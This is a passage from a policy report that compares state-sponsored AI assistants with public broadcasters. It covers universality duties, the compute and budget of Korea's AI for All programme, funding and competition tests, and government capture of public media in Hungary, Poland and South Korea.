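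A regulator could require operators to keep a dated record of each model, system prompt and retrieval setting, and to report any change before it reaches users. The auditor could then run a short test after every update and a full one at regular intervals and before elections. The auditor would need to keep some of the questions and the grading model fixed, and run them on saved copies of earlier versions, to tell whether the assistant or the test has changed. A government that only buys subscriptions may have no right to those copies unless its contract includes that right.

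## What would universality require, and what would it cost?

An assistant fails the public if many people can't use it, even if it treats every side fairly. Public broadcasters have had to provide national coverage, free use, minority languages, access for disabled people and something for every group. Some countries also give these broadcasters prominence on other companies' devices. An assistant can meet several of these requirements more cheaply than a broadcaster can, but not free use, because every reply takes computing time.

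### The parts of the duty

#### Coverage

Japan's Broadcasting Act requires NHK, the public broadcaster, to provide programmes that can be received throughout the country. In Britain, the transmitters for the main public channels reach about 98.5 per cent of households. An assistant can use existing phone and internet networks, so the people it misses are mostly those who lack a suitable device, lack the skills to use it or are not registered.

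GOV.UK Chat is available through the GOV.UK app, which requires a suitable device and a GOV.UK One Login account. People who lack either can still read the GOV.UK website, but they have to find the right page themselves. Malta's course requirement will tend to exclude people who are short of time, read with difficulty or doubt that AI is for them. Training is worth offering, since Orchinik and Rand found that even a short warning gives some protection against political persuasion, but Malta could offer the course without requiring it.

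Korea has done more to remove such barriers. In the consortia's bid presentations, 50 of the 100 points were for accessibility and plans to win users, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*. Another 30 points were for quality, stability and security combined. SK Telecom and LG Uplus, a telecommunications company in Kakao's consortium, will each offer a phone service. But people may still have to register separately with each of the three assistants, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토"*.

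The companies' user numbers are a poor measure of coverage. KT's partners have more than 60 million user contacts between them (서, 2026, *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*), but the country has only 52 million people, so the total must count many of them more than once. Each consortium hopes for about 5 million monthly users by the end of the year, and most of those could come from the 23 million people who already use generative AI. The ministry would learn more about coverage by counting users who had never tried an assistant before.

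#### Free use

Public broadcasting is free only at the point of use. British households that need a television licence pay £180 a year. Germany set its household levy at €18.36 a month in 2021, with exemptions for people on certain benefits. Neither charge rises with the amount a household watches.

Malta's subscriptions are free for a year, after which people must pay or go back to the ordinary free version. Korea promises unlimited free use, but the science ministry will let companies charge for some advanced functions as long as the basic ones stay free. Someone therefore has to decide which functions are basic. Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, points out that the public will probably blame the government if the companies limit use to save money. If the government demands more free functions, it will interfere in the companies' pricing and design. Agreeing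 on a written minimum before launch would reduce both problems.

#### Minority languages

Swiss law requires the public broadcaster SRG to provide services of equal value in German, French and Italian, and at least one radio service in Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak. In Britain, the Broadcasting Act 1990 required the BBC to supply the Welsh-language channel S4C with at least ten hours of programmes a week.

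A model can produce Romansh without a studio or presenters, and Apertus's developers included the language in its training. But a model may make more mistakes in a small language because it has learned from less text. Small languages can also cost more to serve, because a model may have to process more word fragments for the same text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the number of fragments can differ by up to 15 times between languages. A duty of equal value should therefore set standards for accuracy and speed in each language. Malta would have difficulty enforcing such standards for Maltese because OpenAI controls the model.

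#### Access for disabled people

Under Britain's Communications Act, the standard long-term targets for television channels are subtitles on 80 per cent of programmes, audio description on 10 per cent and signing on 5 per cent. American rules require captions on all new English-language programmes that are not exempt.

For an assistant, the equivalent is to offer several ways to ask questions and receive answers. A phone line helps many blind people but excludes most deaf people, while a text window does the reverse. Someone with a learning disability may need short sentences and one step at a time. GOV.UK Chat must already comply with British accessibility regulations for public-sector websites and apps. These rules mainly cover the interface, so a separate test should check that the answers are equally good in every format. A spoken summary of a benefit rule, for example, might leave out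 an exception that the written answer includes.

#### Something for every group

Germany's public broadcasters must run a service for people aged 14 to 29, called funk. Australia set up a second public broadcaster, SBS, to provide multilingual and multicultural programmes. These duties discourage broadcasters from giving all their airtime to the largest audience.

A beekeeper and a football fan can use an assistant at the same time, whereas a broadcaster has to divide its airtime between them. An assistant is more likely to fall short by answering unusual questions poorly. Usage-based funding can make this worse. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, expects to allocate next year's processor budget largely by how much people use each Korean service. A company would then gain more from an office worker who chats for hours than from an elderly farmer who phones twice a year about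 a subsidy. The ministry could correct this by giving extra weight to first-time users and to people whom other assistants serve badly.

#### Prominence

Britain's Media Act 2024 requires major smart-TV platforms to give the public broadcasters' apps appropriate prominence. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty requires that public broadcasters be easy to find in menus. Without such rules, a manufacturer could sell the best position on the screen to the highest bidder.

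The best position for an assistant is probably the button or spoken command that opens a phone's default assistant, which Apple, Google or the phone's maker controls. Kakao and KT can promote their services through their own products, but a small public provider might need a legal right to appear among the choices. Governments should be slower to grant this right than they were to grant similar rights to broadcasters, because if a ministry controls an assistant's answers, private companies would be forced to promote the government's views.

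### Personal answers and a shared conversation

Universal broadcasting also gave people something in common. When much of a country watched the same evening news, viewers who disagreed about a tax bill could argue about the same report. An assistant might give two neighbours accurate but different explanations of the bill, and neither would see the other's. Memory could increase these differences, and KT's assistant will remember users' interests, schedules and unfinished tasks if they consent.

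The loss of a shared bulletin is easy to exaggerate, because audiences had already divided among hundreds of channels and online feeds, and the bulletin never suited people who couldn't follow its vocabulary. A person can ask an assistant what a deficit is without embarrassment, and may then be better able to join the argument. Personal answers can serve universality by bringing more people into public debate, provided the debate still has some common material.

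An operator could provide that material by publishing a common answer, with sources, to each major question about elections, budgets and new laws. The assistant could explain it in simpler words or apply it to the user's circumstances, but would have to keep the same facts and main arguments. Journalists and opposition parties could then read and challenge the common answer. A mistake in it would reach everybody, as a mistake on the evening news does, but many more people could notice it.

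### How many people can 512 processors serve?

Korea's promise of unlimited use depends on computing capacity. Suppose 10 million people a day each receive 10 replies of 500 tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. These are assumptions, since the services have not yet opened to the public. With the government's 512 Nvidia B200 processors, the sum is:

10,000,000 × 10 × 500 = 50 billion tokens a day

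50 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 512 processors ≈ 1,130 tokens per second for each processor

People ask more questions in the evening than at four in the morning. If peak demand is three times the average, each processor must produce about 3,400 tokens per second at that peak.

Nvidia's published tests suggest that this is feasible. According to *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026), a B200 can generate about 10,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At that speed, the 512 processors could handle nearly three times the assumed load. Nam similarly calculated that the 256 processors each operator was then due to receive could serve about 18.4 million people a day, assuming four questions per person per day and a peak six times the average.

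Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference, as the next table shows. The first row is the original case, and each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Peak tokens per second for each processor |
|---|---|
| 10 replies of 500 tokens, peak three times the average | 3,400 |
| 4 replies a day | 1,400 |
| Peak six times the average | 6,800 |
| 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning before each reply | 17,000 |

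The last case would exceed even Nvidia's figure. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, which takes computation whether or not the user sees it. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to process the question, the system prompt, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents.

The Korean models may be slower than Llama too. At one byte each, the 688 billion parameters of SK Telecom's A.X K2 would fill 688 gigabytes. A B200 has less than 200 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would need at least four processors. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token, so A.X K2 need not be ten times slower than Llama. But if the average speed fell to 1,000 tokens per second per processor, the 512 processors would serve only about 3 million people a day under the original usage assumptions. SK Telecom could send easy questions to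 a smaller model, though that model might give worse answers about complicated benefits.

Each consortium has its own processors. The highest-ranked one received 256 and the other two 128 each, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*. If the 10 million users were split equally among the three, each processor in the two smaller allocations would have to produce about 4,500 tokens per second at the peak, compared with about 2,300 in the largest. One service could slow down while another had spare capacity.

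The ministry plans for fewer users per processor than Nvidia's speed would suggest. Gong Jin-ho, a ministry official, said the 2027 budget could pay to rent about 2,000 B200s, enough to serve about 10 million people a day, as 서 (2026) reported in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. At that ratio of about 5,000 people per processor, this year's 512 could serve about 2.6 million a day. The consortia's targets total 15 million monthly users, so the government's processors would be enough only if no more than about one in six of those users used the service on a given day. The operators also have to invest in their own capacity, which gives them some margin.

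The processors will probably be adequate for a modest launch of a simple chatbot, but they can't support unlimited use. Agents could quickly use up the capacity. If 2 per cent of the 10 million users each ran an agent that generated 500,000 tokens a day, those 200,000 people would use 100 billion tokens, twice the earlier estimate for all ordinary replies, and everyone else would have to wait. A guaranteed daily allowance, with extra capacity for questions about public services, would protect universality better than a promise of no limits.

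### What Korea plans to spend

The government's plan for 2027 allocates 250 billion won to AI for All. Kim Kyung-man said about 170 billion would go to renting processors, 30 billion directly to the three consortia in equal shares, and 50 billion to supporting agents. The National Assembly passed the ministry's budget on 2 December. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) gives the final total for AI as 9.4 trillion won but has no separate figure for AI for All, so 250 billion remains the best available estimate.

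This is a small sum by the standards of public broadcasting. It comes to a little under 1,000 won a month per household, while the licence fee that mainly supports KBS, the national broadcaster, is 2,500 won. If 10 million people received 10 replies a day all year, the processor rental would cost less than 5 won per reply. The cost per reply would be much higher if few people used the assistant, because the government would still have to rent the processors.

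Korean critics are more concerned about quality than price. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, said in August that domestic models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones. Kim Se-woong, a vice-president at Kakao, one of the operators, came close to agreeing when he told reporters that Korean services might find it hard to beat American ones on performance alone, and that his company would concentrate on convenience. A universal broadcaster has to be good enough that wealthier people want it too. If a public assistant is worse than its competitors, people who can afford a better one may keep paying for it, leaving the public service to those who can't.

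Some of the spending may also duplicate other projects. Parliament's budget office listed AI for All among similar state services, along with a platform for public complaints and the interior ministry's AI assistant for citizens, as 서 (2026) reported in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. It is also unclear how long the state will pay. Kim Won-bae reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet the service would be free through 2028, after which private companies would take the lead. That would end the guarantee two years before the 2030 date in Stan's article.

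### Who should pay?

General taxation suits a universal service well, because people with higher incomes usually pay more and nobody loses access for missing a bill. Norway replaced its broadcasting licence fee with tax funding in 2020. The main drawback is that ministers can use an annual budget to pressure the provider.

A household fee gives the provider a steadier income and lets the public see the price. But poor households usually pay as much as rich ones, and people who never use an assistant would resent the bill. At Korea's planned level of spending, a separate fee would hardly justify the cost of collecting it. It would make more sense for a public broadcaster that already receives a fee to run the assistant as one of its services.

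User charges discourage waste, which matters more for an assistant than for a broadcast, but they also exclude the people the service most needs to reach. At the cabinet meeting Kim Won-bae describes, President Lee suggested a way around this: give everyone a free minimum and charge for upgraded features. The minimum would have to include enough use to complete a difficult benefit application, or the people with the most complicated problems would use up their allowance first.

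Advertising would keep a state-sponsored assistant free to use, but a person who asks it about debt should not have to wonder whether a lender paid for the advice. Germany limits its main public television channels to an average of 20 minutes of advertising per working day, with none after 8 pm. An assistant could keep advertisements separate from its answers, as OpenAI has promised to do in ChatGPT, but the operator would still earn more from conversations that advertisers like. The operator would also compete for advertising with companies that receive no public money.

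The best arrangement is probably a tax-funded minimum service, with charges for heavy use of agents. Multi-year budgets would suit it better than annual ones because the operator needs to rent processors in advance.

### Competitors and the tests before launch

A free service can take customers from companies that have to charge. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, warned that government-built chatbots could crowd out private firms, and urged public bodies to buy Korean companies' products instead (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). AI for All partly follows that advice, because private companies run it and must also use models from other Korean companies. But this helps only the companies that take part. Naver, a web company that already offers free AI services, stayed out, partly because of the programme's rules and tight timetable, according to Nam.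 It now faces three rivals with state-funded processors.

Competition from a public service can push private companies to improve, and a price cut benefits users even if rivals dislike it. But a subsidy can also drive out a service that people would have preferred, or stop anyone from starting one. European broadcasting law therefore requires somebody to weigh, before a major new service begins, its public benefit against the damage it could do.

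#### Three versions of the test

The European Commission polices state aid, public support that could distort competition between companies. Under its 2009 guidance on broadcasting, governments should hold an open public consultation and then examine significant new audiovisual services before they launch. The examiner must consider whether each service meets society's democratic, social and cultural needs and how it would affect the market.

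Germany introduced its three-step test in 2009, after private broadcasters complained to the European Commission about public broadcasters' online services. A broadcaster must show that a new online service meets social needs, and state how much it will add to the quality of competition between media and what it will cost. Outside experts assess the market effects, and competitors can comment. The broadcaster's own supervisory council then decides by at least a two-thirds majority of the members present.

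The BBC's board applies a public interest test to any material change in its public services. The change's public value must justify any harm to fair and effective competition, and the BBC must take reasonable steps to avoid unnecessary harm. Ofcom can then carry out its own assessment and block the change or attach conditions. This is a stronger check than Germany's because a body that does not run the service makes the final decision.

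#### BBC Jam

BBC Jam was a free website with interactive lessons for children aged 5 to 16. The British government approved it in 2003, on conditions that included that it differ from commercial products and complement them. The European Commission cleared its funding the same year. The BBC launched it in January 2006 with a budget of £150 million. Educational publishers continued to object that it was damaging their business, and they complained to the Commission that the BBC was breaking the conditions.

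In March 2007 the BBC Trust suspended BBC Jam, which had some 170,000 registered users. The Trust asked managers for a new proposal that could go through a full public value test, a forerunner of the present public interest test, but the service never returned.

The publishers had a reasonable complaint, since a company can hardly sell lessons that the BBC gives away. But the closure doesn't prove that Jam did more harm than good, because nobody completed the new test. It shows that early approval is of limited use if the conditions are vague. "Complementary" had no clear meaning once the BBC and the publishers were both teaching the same school curriculum, and the dispute reached a crisis after schools and children had started to rely on the service.

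#### Applying the test to assistants

A guide such as GOV.UK Chat would probably pass assessment easily, because it explains the government's own services and few companies could sell a close substitute. Korea's general chatbots would be harder to approve. Their phone lines, public-service agents and help for older people are services that the market may neglect, but free essay-writing and holiday planning are already widely available. An assessor might approve the first group and recommend coupons for the second, so that people could choose any company's assistant.

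Korea is not subject to European state-aid rules, and the scoring of the consortia's presentations had no category for the effect on rivals outside the programme. The ministry could still commission an independent assessment of that effect before it distributes the 2027 money, using evidence from the first months of real use. Later changes to what the assistant does, such as adding shopping, advertising or a paid tier, should trigger a new assessment, but a new model that answers the same questions more accurately needn't.

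## How have governments taken over public broadcasters through appointments and new laws?

Governments in Hungary, Poland and South Korea replaced the people who ran public broadcasters, though the broadcasters were still legally required to be impartial. The ruling parties in Hungary and Poland passed new laws to do this, while South Korean governments of both political camps mostly used appointment powers they already had.

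### Hungary

Hungary's 1996 broadcasting law put public television and radio under boards of trustees and divided the political seats equally between governing and opposition parties. But when opposition parties could not agree on whom to nominate in the late 1990s, the first government of Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, let boards operate with only its own nominees.

Fidesz returned to power in 2010 with two-thirds of the seats in parliament and passed a series of media laws that year. The laws created a new regulator, the Media Council, and required parliament to elect its five members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority. Such a rule normally makes a government bargain with the opposition, but Fidesz had enough votes on its own, so its nominees took all five seats.

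The laws also moved most of the staff and assets of public television, radio and the national news agency into one fund, MTVA. The chair of the Media Council, which judged complaints about public television, also appointed the director of MTVA, which produced the programmes. MTVA dismissed about 1,000 employees in 2011. In 2015 the government merged the broadcasting companies into one, Duna, which was formally responsible for the programmes MTVA made.

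In December 2011 two employees went on hunger strike after a news programme blurred the face of a former Supreme Court president. During the 2022 election campaign, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television to present his platform.

#### Measuring the 2026 campaign

The most detailed recent measurements are in the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) by ODIHR, which observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). From 9 March until the election on 12 April, ODIHR's staff recorded how much coverage six television channels gave each political actor, and in what tone. The table shows the results for the public news channel M1 and two private channels. Tisza was the main opposition party.

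| Channel | Government | Fidesz | Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public) | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Hír TV (private) | 20% | 60% | 18% |

Airtime alone is weak evidence of bias, because governments do things that deserve coverage. Tone is stronger evidence, and M1's coverage was mostly neutral or positive about Fidesz and mostly negative about Tisza. Two private channels, RTL and ATV, covered the same campaign and were balanced overall, so the events can't explain M1's slant.

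Hungarian law still required public media to provide balanced coverage. But ODIHR found that the Media Council failed to address unbalanced coverage during the campaign. Most people with complaints went instead to the National Election Commission, where members aligned with Fidesz regularly voted as a bloc. The commission found several violations by public media, but its highest fine was less than 2 million forints, or about €5,200, and the supreme court reduced it to a sixth of that amount.

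The courts did not settle the matter either. When supreme court judges found that coverage had been biased, the Constitutional Court annulled their rulings for insufficient reasoning. The judges reached the same conclusions with new reasons, and the Constitutional Court annulled those rulings too. On the third attempt, one panel yielded to the Constitutional Court.

#### After the election

Fidesz's landslide defeat evidently did not lead staff at the Hungarian public channel M1 to adopt a new standard of fairness. M1's news sounded different for two days, but only because the managers responsible for political content had disappeared, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026). The old tone had returned by the time the incoming prime minister, Péter Magyar, came in for an interview that Wednesday.

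Magyar's party, Tisza, submitted a bill on 12 June, and parliament adopted it on 23 June by 145 votes to 39. The law ended the terms of the Media Council and of public media's senior executives, and provided for two new companies to replace Duna and MTVA. ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026) reported that the executives' terms ended on 27 June, the day after the law was published.

On 7 July the interim management relieved M1's head of news of his duties, as Tóbiás (2026) reported in *Átvilágítással és fejcserékkel indult az MTVA megújítása*. M1 went off the air for nearly four hours the same day. Viewers saw a black screen with an apology for untrustworthy information, according to The Munich Eye's *Hungary Initiates Major Overhaul of Public Media with Broadcast Suspension*. The channel suspended its news programmes until further notice.

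A new Independent Public Media Board now oversees the broadcaster. The governing party, the opposition and professional associations each nominate three of its nine members. In November the candidates for director general presented their plans in a livestream. The board then chose Attila Kert, head of Euronews in Hungary, by six votes to one, according to Teraz.sk's *Novým šéfom verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku je Attila Kert* (2026). Kert has promised to restore the broadcaster's credibility and investigate Russian influence there, according to his employer, Euronews (2026).

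These changes are promising, but nobody has yet shown that the new service is impartial. The best test would be to repeat ODIHR's measurements at the next election and see how M1 treats Fidesz in opposition.

### Poland

Poland's constitution requires a broadcasting council, KRRiT, to protect free speech and the public interest in radio and television. Under the original Broadcasting Act of 1992, KRRiT chose the supervisory boards of public broadcasters, including the television company TVP. The act requires the broadcasters' programmes to be pluralistic, impartial, balanced and independent.

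Poland's Law and Justice party won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. On 30 December parliament passed a short law that ended the terms of all board members at the public television broadcaster TVP and Polish Radio and let the treasury minister choose their successors. President Andrzej Duda signed it on 7 January 2016. The next day the minister made Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, president of TVP.

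That summer parliament transferred the minister's power to a new National Media Council. The lower house elected three of its five members, and the president appointed two from candidates put forward by the opposition. The first three members elected by the lower house were all Law and Justice MPs, so the opposition had seats but could not block the council's decisions. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the earlier law had wrongly excluded KRRiT from the appointments, but Law and Justice left the new council in place.

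More than 200 journalists resigned or lost their jobs at public media in the first year. International observers of the 2020 presidential election concluded that TVP acted as a campaign vehicle for Duda and often portrayed his main challenger as a threat to Polish values. At the 2023 parliamentary election, observers again found that TVP promoted the ruling party and was openly hostile to the opposition. The Broadcasting Act still required impartiality, but by then Law and Justice and its allies had also chosen most of the KRRiT members who were supposed to enforce it.

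#### The takeover of December 2023

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023. Donald Tusk's new coalition could not change the law without Duda's signature, and it was well short of the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto. On 19 December the lower house passed a non-binding resolution calling for the state to restore order in public media. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, then used company law to dismiss TVP's board and appoint a new one, acting on behalf of the state, which owned all the shares.

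TVP's news channel went off the air, and Law and Justice politicians occupied TVP buildings in protest. The evening news returned under a new name, *19.30*. After Duda vetoed a bill that included money for public media, Sienkiewicz put TVP, Polish Radio and the national news agency into liquidation. Liquidation normally closes a company, but these kept operating, now under managers the minister had chosen.

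Judges and officials disagreed about whether this was lawful. In January 2024 a registry court refused to record TVP's new board, but in April the registry recorded the liquidation. Meanwhile, the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against the government's use of company law. The government rejected that ruling because parliament had already lawfully elected other people to some of the judges' seats in 2015. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had criticised TVP under Law and Justice, also had serious doubts about the minister's method.

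#### Reform without the president's agreement

In June 2026 the public media companies were still in liquidation. Tadeusz Kowalski, a member of KRRiT, expected a new media law to reach President Karol Nawrocki by the end of July and allow the liquidation to end, according to Press.pl's *Nowa ustawa medialna pod koniec lipca na biurku prezydenta Karola Nawrockiego*. Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported in the 2025 election, can veto the law.

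Parliament also tried to replace KRRiT. The council's members lose their seats if both houses reject its annual report and the president agrees. Both houses rejected the latest report, but President Nawrocki refused to agree, as Mokrzanowska (2026) reported in *Nawrocki zablokował decyzję parlamentu. „Kategorycznie nie*. This check could protect either an independent council or a partisan one from parliament.

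The two sides have largely swapped complaints. In August 2026 the conservative outlet wPolityce.pl accused *19.30* of spreading propaganda about Nawrocki's vetoes, in an article titled *Paszkwil neo-TVP wymierzony w prezydenta! Jaka jest prawda?*. The article shows that the new managers have not won the trust of people who supported the old ones, though one hostile article is poor evidence of bias at TVP. The way the new managers took office has made that trust harder to win.

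### South Korea

Korean law has long required broadcasting to be fair, but for years it let the governing side control appointments. The broadcasting regulator recommended the 11 directors of KBS, the national broadcaster, and the country's president appointed them. The regulator also appointed the nine directors of the foundation that owns most of MBC, a public broadcaster that relies mainly on advertising. By custom, the governing side chose seven of the KBS directors and six of the foundation's. The directors then chose or nominated the head of each broadcaster.

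The directors' terms did not end when the government changed, so a new president often faced a board with a majority from the other camp. Removing one or two directors early could change the majority.

#### A sequence of dismissals

In 2008, under South Korea's conservative president Lee Myung-bak, the regulator replaced a KBS board member who had just lost a university job. After a critical state audit, the board's new majority asked Lee to dismiss the KBS president, Jung Yun-joo, and he did. MBC got a new president in 2010. In 2012, journalists went on strike at both broadcasters, for 95 days at KBS and 170 at MBC. They accused their presidents of slanting the news in the government's favour and wanted them to resign. MBC dismissed several strike leaders.

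The liberal Moon Jae-in became president in 2017, and staff at both broadcasters went on strike again that September. At MBC, the foundation's majority changed after two directors resigned, and in November the foundation dismissed MBC's president, Kim Jang-kyum. Kim is now the opposition legislator who asked who would compensate people for AI for All's mistakes. At KBS, the regulator had a director dismissed over the use of a company credit card, and the new majority voted in January 2018 to remove KBS's president, Ko Dae-young.

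The same steps followed in 2023 under the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol. The government removed two KBS directors, the board's majority changed, and the broadcaster's president, Kim Eui-chul, lost his post in September. Park Min succeeded him in November. KBS immediately replaced prominent news anchors and took a current affairs programme off the schedule. Park then apologised for the broadcaster's past bias.

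Yoon's government had less success with MBC. In July 2024, the regulator had only two of its five commissioners, both appointed by Yoon. They chose six new directors for MBC's foundation on the day they took office. A court suspended the appointments in August, and MBC's management stayed in place.

Each government could say that it was correcting its predecessor's bias. The Supreme Court ruled that the dismissals of Jung, under a conservative government, and Ko, under a liberal one, were unlawful. The rulings came in 2012 and 2023, long after both men's terms would have ended, so a government could get the change of management it wanted even if it later lost in court.

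There is less evidence about broadcast content in South Korea than in Hungary, because South Korea does not belong to the OSCE and ODIHR does not monitor its elections. Strikes and cancelled programmes show that many journalists saw political interference, but they don't measure how much the news changed. Park's apology, like the one Hungary's public television made in 2026, can't settle the matter either, because a new management has reason to apologise whether it is restoring impartiality or ending it.

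#### The 2025 acts

In August 2025, after the liberal Lee Jae Myung became president, South Korea's National Assembly passed three laws on KBS, MBC and the educational broadcaster EBS. The laws increased the KBS board from 11 to 15 members. Political parties in the Assembly choose six, and the rest come from KBS staff, its viewers' committee, academic societies and lawyers' associations. A panel of at least 100 members of the public helps choose the broadcaster's president, and staff must approve the head of news.

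Conservatives objected that journalists' unions and sympathetic associations would give liberals a lasting majority. The objection deserves attention because an academic society's nominee can be as partisan as a party's. Still, no government can directly fill a majority of the new board's seats, whereas the old custom guaranteed the government a majority.

The law required a new KBS board within three months. But the Assembly had also replaced the regulator, and the new commission did not have enough members to write the necessary rules. When the deadline passed in November 2025, the acts had changed who could nominate directors, but the old board still ran KBS. The same commission is now preparing South Korea's law on protecting users of AI services.

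### What the cases share

In all three countries, the governing side could get a majority on the bodies that chose the broadcasters' leaders. The reforms of 2025 and 2026 reduced its share of the seats.

| Body | Seats | Seats for the governing side |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Media Council, 2010 | 5 | 5 |
| Poland's National Media Council, 2016 | 5 | 3 |
| KBS board, by custom before 2025 | 11 | 7 |
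| MBC's foundation, by custom before 2025 | 9 | 6 |
| Hungary's new public media board, 2026 | 9 | 3 |
| KBS board under the 2025 act | 15 | Part of the 6 for all parties |

A law may guarantee the opposition some seats, but these are of limited use if a bare majority can still choose the chief executive. Opposition members can publicise what happens, as they did in Poland, but can't prevent it.

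None of these governments needed to abolish the duty of impartiality, because the regulators were unlikely to enforce it against them. Hungary's Media Council ignored the bias on M1, and Poland's KRRiT did little to restrain TVP. Under Yoon, South Korea's broadcasting standards commission went beyond inaction and used fairness rules to penalise MBC for reports critical of the government, though courts suspended many of the penalties.

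The same problem could arise with state-sponsored assistants. If a ministry chose both an assistant's operator and the people who tested its impartiality, a strict standard might not restrain the ministry at all.

Replacing managers also affects the employees who stay. *Public Service Media in the Age of Platforms* (Johnson, Bruun and colleagues, 2025) cites staff at TVP who said that political appointments had led people to follow simple routines that would be safe under any management, and to avoid new ideas for fear of becoming unnecessary. A government may need to give few orders once employees have learned what is safe.

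Britain has a milder version of the same weakness. Born and Lewis point out in *Public service media* that the British government makes key appointments to both the BBC's board and Ofcom. When the BBC's director general and head of news resigned in November 2025, people argued publicly about whether politically appointed board members had pushed them out. This is far from the Hungarian system, but a British government with a large majority would face few legal obstacles to moving closer to it.

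### How common is capture, and does it change votes?

The State Media Monitor, a project founded by the media researcher Marius Dragomir, tries to count captured outlets worldwide. Its researchers examine who funds each outlet, who owns and governs it, and whether the government controls its editorial decisions. They use laws, budgets, local experts and content studies to place each outlet in one of seven categories. In the 2025 edition, they covered about 600 outlets in some 170 countries and concluded that more than four in five lacked editorial independence.

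The count shows that independence is unusual among media that states fund or run. It is a weaker guide to how much propaganda people receive, because a small government newspaper counts as much as a national television network. A yes-or-no judgement also hides the difference between a broadcaster that avoids a few subjects and one that campaigns for the government. Many of these outlets have been under government control from the start, so the count does not estimate how often independent broadcasters lose their independence.

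The economists Ruben Durante and Brian Knight studied Italian television before and after Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition won the 2001 election. They found that news on the public broadcaster, RAI, moved to the right. Some left-leaning viewers switched to RAI's third channel, where the left kept more influence, so the change affected them less.

Access to an independent channel can also change votes. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government and reached only part of the country. They compared otherwise similar areas with and without its signal, and estimated that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. That is far more than the effect of a typical political advertisement, probably because Russia was a new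 democracy with weak parties and few other sources of news. The estimate should not be applied directly to Hungary, Poland or AI assistants.

Governing parties that have taken over public television can still lose power, as happened in Poland in 2023 and in Hungary in 2026. These defeats don't show that biased coverage had no effect, because nobody knows how much larger the losses would have been without it.

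### Can a government restore a captured broadcaster lawfully?

The Polish government had reasons not to wait. The National Media Council's members could stay until 2028, and local and European elections were due within six months. Duda would probably have vetoed a new law. The Constitutional Tribunal's 2016 ruling, made before Law and Justice had appointed most of its judges, also cast doubt on the whole appointment system. The government argued that if the council had no valid power to appoint TVP's managers, ordinary company law applied and the shareholder could replace them.

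This argument has a serious gap, because the tribunal had objected to laws that excluded KRRiT from the appointments, and Sienkiewicz excluded it too. The defects in the old appointments were a good reason to remove TVP's managers, but they did not entitle a minister to choose their replacements. The law creating the National Media Council was also still in force, and a resolution of one house of parliament could not repeal it. A later government could use company law in the same way against managers who were doing their jobs properly.

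Defenders of the takeover can reply that following the law strictly would have rewarded the party that broke the rules first. Law and Justice had filled the council, KRRiT and much of the tribunal, so a government that sought these bodies' approval might have waited for years while TVP campaigned against it. This is probably the best argument for acting quickly, but it justifies only a temporary arrangement, and by June 2026 the liquidation had lasted two and a half years. Sienkiewicz could at least have asked a panel from outside politics to choose the interim managers, and set a date for them to leave.

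Hungary's new government had a much clearer legal basis, because it could change the law itself, but its procedure still drew criticism. Parliament passed the bill in only 11 days, and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) objected to the lack of meaningful consultation beforehand. The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) accepted the need for speed but called for proper consultation on the fuller reform the government had promised for the autumn. Ilona Kocsi, the president of a Hungarian journalists' association, told the news site Média1 that professional members should have a majority on the new board, not a third of the seats.

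Tisza could act lawfully because it had won a two-thirds majority, as Fidesz had in 2010. With a smaller victory, it might have faced the same choice as the Polish government. Long terms and rules requiring large majorities make an independent body harder to capture, but also harder to repair once captured. A charter that gives a public assistant's board members long terms should therefore also let a court, but not a minister, remove them for serious misconduct.

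## How have governments used money, orders and threats against public broadcasters?

A government that can't or would rather not replace a broadcaster's managers can still influence it by withdrawing money, forbidding particular content, or threatening penalties.

### Money: the end of federal funding in the United States

Public broadcasting in the United States consists of about 1,500 local radio and television stations rather than one national broadcaster. The stations choose their own programmes, and many buy programmes from two non-profits, National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS). From 1967 most federal money for the system went through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit body whose board the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The law barred federal officials from controlling the CPB or the stations. From 1975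 Congress approved the money two years ahead, to separate programming decisions from annual budget fights.

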